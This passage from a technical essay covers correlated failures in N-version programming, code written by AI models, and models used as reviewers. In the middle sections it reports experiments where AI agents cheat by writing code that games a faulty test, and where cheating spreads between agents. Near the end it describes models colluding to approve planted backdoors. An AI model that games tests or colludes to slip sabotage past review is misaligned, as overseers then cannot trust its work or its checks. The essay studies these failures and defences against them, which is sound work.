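About half the faults the researchers found involved more than one program. For example, each program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked for only one of these angles. The shared faults that the researchers examined first all involved programs from both universities, so local teaching is unlikely to explain them.

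Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of describing it inaccurately. The experiment covered one small program, and Knight and Leveson had concluded only that extra versions may help less than multiplying the failure rates suggests, not that they are useless.

### Versions written by models

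In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. The 23 models each attempted the original specification in three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the first 200 tests. On the next million tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected.

Most of the faulty programs had the same mistake. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through them has a radius of 13.

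Using a different company's agent made little difference. Among pairs of programs that each failed at least once, 65% of pairs from the same agent system failed exactly the same tests, compared with 55% of pairs from different systems.

Majority voting still helped. The average number of failures per million tests fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. However, one program accounted for more than half of the failures. The other 47 averaged about 173, so much of the gain came from outvoting that one program.

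Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, covered more ground, with 12 models and 224 contest problems. They worked out how much majority voting would improve reliability if the programs failed independently, then measured how much of that improvement they really got:

| Programs written by | Three versions | Five versions |
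|---|---|---|
| The same model | 27% | 24% |
| At least two different models | 44% | 44% |

Mixing models is better than asking one model repeatedly, but it gives less than half the benefit independence would bring. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. The strongest pair of models was slightly less reliable than the best single model (0.97 against 0.98), so choosing a good model may matter more than adding a second one. The study did not include the largest models, which may behave differently.

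Failures overlapped most on edge cases, such as the largest values a problem allows. This is a problem for the payment executor, whose flaw appears only with very large amounts. Several models could easily write versions that all store amounts in 32 bits, and those versions would then produce the same wrong answer.

Pairing a program written by a person with one written by a model may work better. Almeida and colleagues paired programs that people had submitted to a contest site before AI coding was common with programs from 14 models. They counted a pair as failing only if both programs were wrong on the same test. On three tasks, the pairs failed about 2.3, 8.2 and 15.2 times less often than single programs, and different cases tended to be hard for people and for models. This measure suits a payment limit because a company can refuse any payment that either program rejects.

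The gain varied a lot between the three tasks, though, and all of the tasks were small. Programmers today also often use AI, which would make their code less independent of a model's. Models also learn from human code. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) found that when older models completed error-prone code, 44% of the bugs they produced were identical to past bugs in that code.

### The same wrong answers

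Models share errors outside programming as well. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. The overlap was greater for models from the same company and for more accurate models, even from different companies.

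Some shared errors happen because certain wrong answers are tempting. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) allowed for that in a study of 38 newer models and still found more agreement than chance would produce. The study also measured how differently the models write by testing how well a compression program could shrink two models' answers together. The excess agreement was about half as large for the most different pairs as for the most similar. A company could use a measure like this to choose a second model, but that model would still share some of the first one's errors.

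When models share errors, their majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

These percentages don't carry over directly to code, because a program can be wrong in far more ways than the few a multiple-choice question allows.

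### Models as reviewers

Developers often ask a second model to review code, and Kling used several when porting LibJS. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports an experiment in which reviewers looked for 150 errors planted in code and documents that Claude had written. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair. The mixed pair may therefore have found more errors than the Claude pair because GPT-5.4 was a better reviewer, rather than because the two models differed.

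Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, show how much the choice of reviewer matters. One model wrote a program, and a reviewer could correct it but not run it. The table gives the share of 116 programming problems solved:

| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

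GPT-5.5 broke more of Claude's programs than it repaired. A reviewer that can only report problems wouldn't break programs, though checking its false alarms would still take time.

Sometimes every reviewer misses the same flaws. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), five models reviewed 150 code samples, and all five missed every bug in 19 of the samples.

A model's review of its own work is particularly unreliable. *Articulate but Wrong* (2026) reports that when models modernised old code and accidentally changed what it did, they approved 83 of their 262 mistakes. Five models missed almost none of their own mistakes, but another five missed between 20% and 100%, so a company should test the model it plans to use. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models failed to recognise 21% of the proven vulnerabilities in their own code.

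*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) found that tests caught 25% of faults when a model wrote them from the task description alone, but only 14% when it wrote them after producing the faulty code. Having the model write its tests first is an easy way to make them more independent of the code.

### Agents that copy each other's cheating

Agents can also become less independent while they work. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents in November 2026 to see whether cheating spreads. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which only incorrect code could pass. The agents were told not to write code aimed at particular tests and to report any impossible task.

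When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared file of their teammates' earlier submissions. Of those who saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Both cases used the same model and rule, so testing an agent alone would have missed most of the problem.

An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one cheated anyway. In networks of 256 agents, where no agent's work was labelled, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

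A shared codebase resembles Vaid's shared file. Agents read existing code before they add to it, and merging code in effect marks it as accepted. Suppose 16 agents, the number that wrote Claude's C compiler, each have a 7% chance of cheating on a task like this. If they work separately, there is a 69% chance that at least one cheats, and on average about one does. If the project merges that agent's work where the others can see it, most of them might cheat too.

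Vaid's experiments are probably close to the worst case. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, every task had a test that code could pass only by cheating, and most of the agents ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the cheating largely disappeared.

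Vaid recommends that projects run hidden tests before merging anything. A warning from an honest agent worked much better before a cheat was accepted. After a warning about an unlabelled cheat, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% after the same warning about an accepted one. It also seems sensible to hide rejected code from other agents, though Vaid did not test this.

### Attackers and colluding models

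The failure rates above describe mistakes and cheating that spreads by example. They can't be used to estimate the risk from deliberate coordination, because an attacker doesn't pick a flaw at random. Two checks might together miss only one flaw in 10,000, but someone who knows which one can get past both every time. Even checks with no fault in common can fail together. The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture got past two Lean checkers by combining unrelated bugs.

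Models could also collude. A model that planted a backdoor might later review the code and approve it, and two copies with the same goal might do this without communicating. None of these experiments measured collusion. A backdoor would get past a model from another company only if that model shared the goal, missed the backdoor or was persuaded to approve it. Such a reviewer could therefore be a useful safeguard against sabotage even if it makes many of the same unintentional mistakes as the model that wrote the code.

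### Which checks need independence

Not every second check depends on failure rates:

| Check | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Majority vote among several programs | Most versions are rarely wrong on the same input |
| Second reviewer or set of tests | It catches many of the flaws that the first one misses |
| Second proof kernel | No false proof gets past both kernels |
| Second rebuilder | Nobody has tampered with both builds in the same way |
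| DDC | The second compiler does not carry a matching attack |

The first two need something close to statistical independence, so the evidence on shared errors applies to them directly. A second kernel is useful mainly against dishonest authors, and average failure rates don't predict the risk they pose.

Rebuilding and diverse double-compiling (DDC) need much less independence, because an ordinary mistake in one build nearly always shows up as a mismatch. Knight and Leveson's result concerns shared mistakes, so it is not an argument against DDC.

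Where a check does need independence, that independence is very hard to confirm. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish it at the very low failure rates life-critical software requires. To be 95% confident that two payment checks fail together less than once in a billion payments, testers would need to run about three billion random payments without a joint failure.

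A company could test a more modest claim by planting 300 known flaws in copies of its executor and running both checks on each copy. If no flaw got past both checks, the company could be 95% confident that together they miss less than about 1% of flaws of that kind. Showing that they miss less than 0.01%, the figure obtained by multiplying the two checks' separate miss rates, would take about 30,000 planted flaws.
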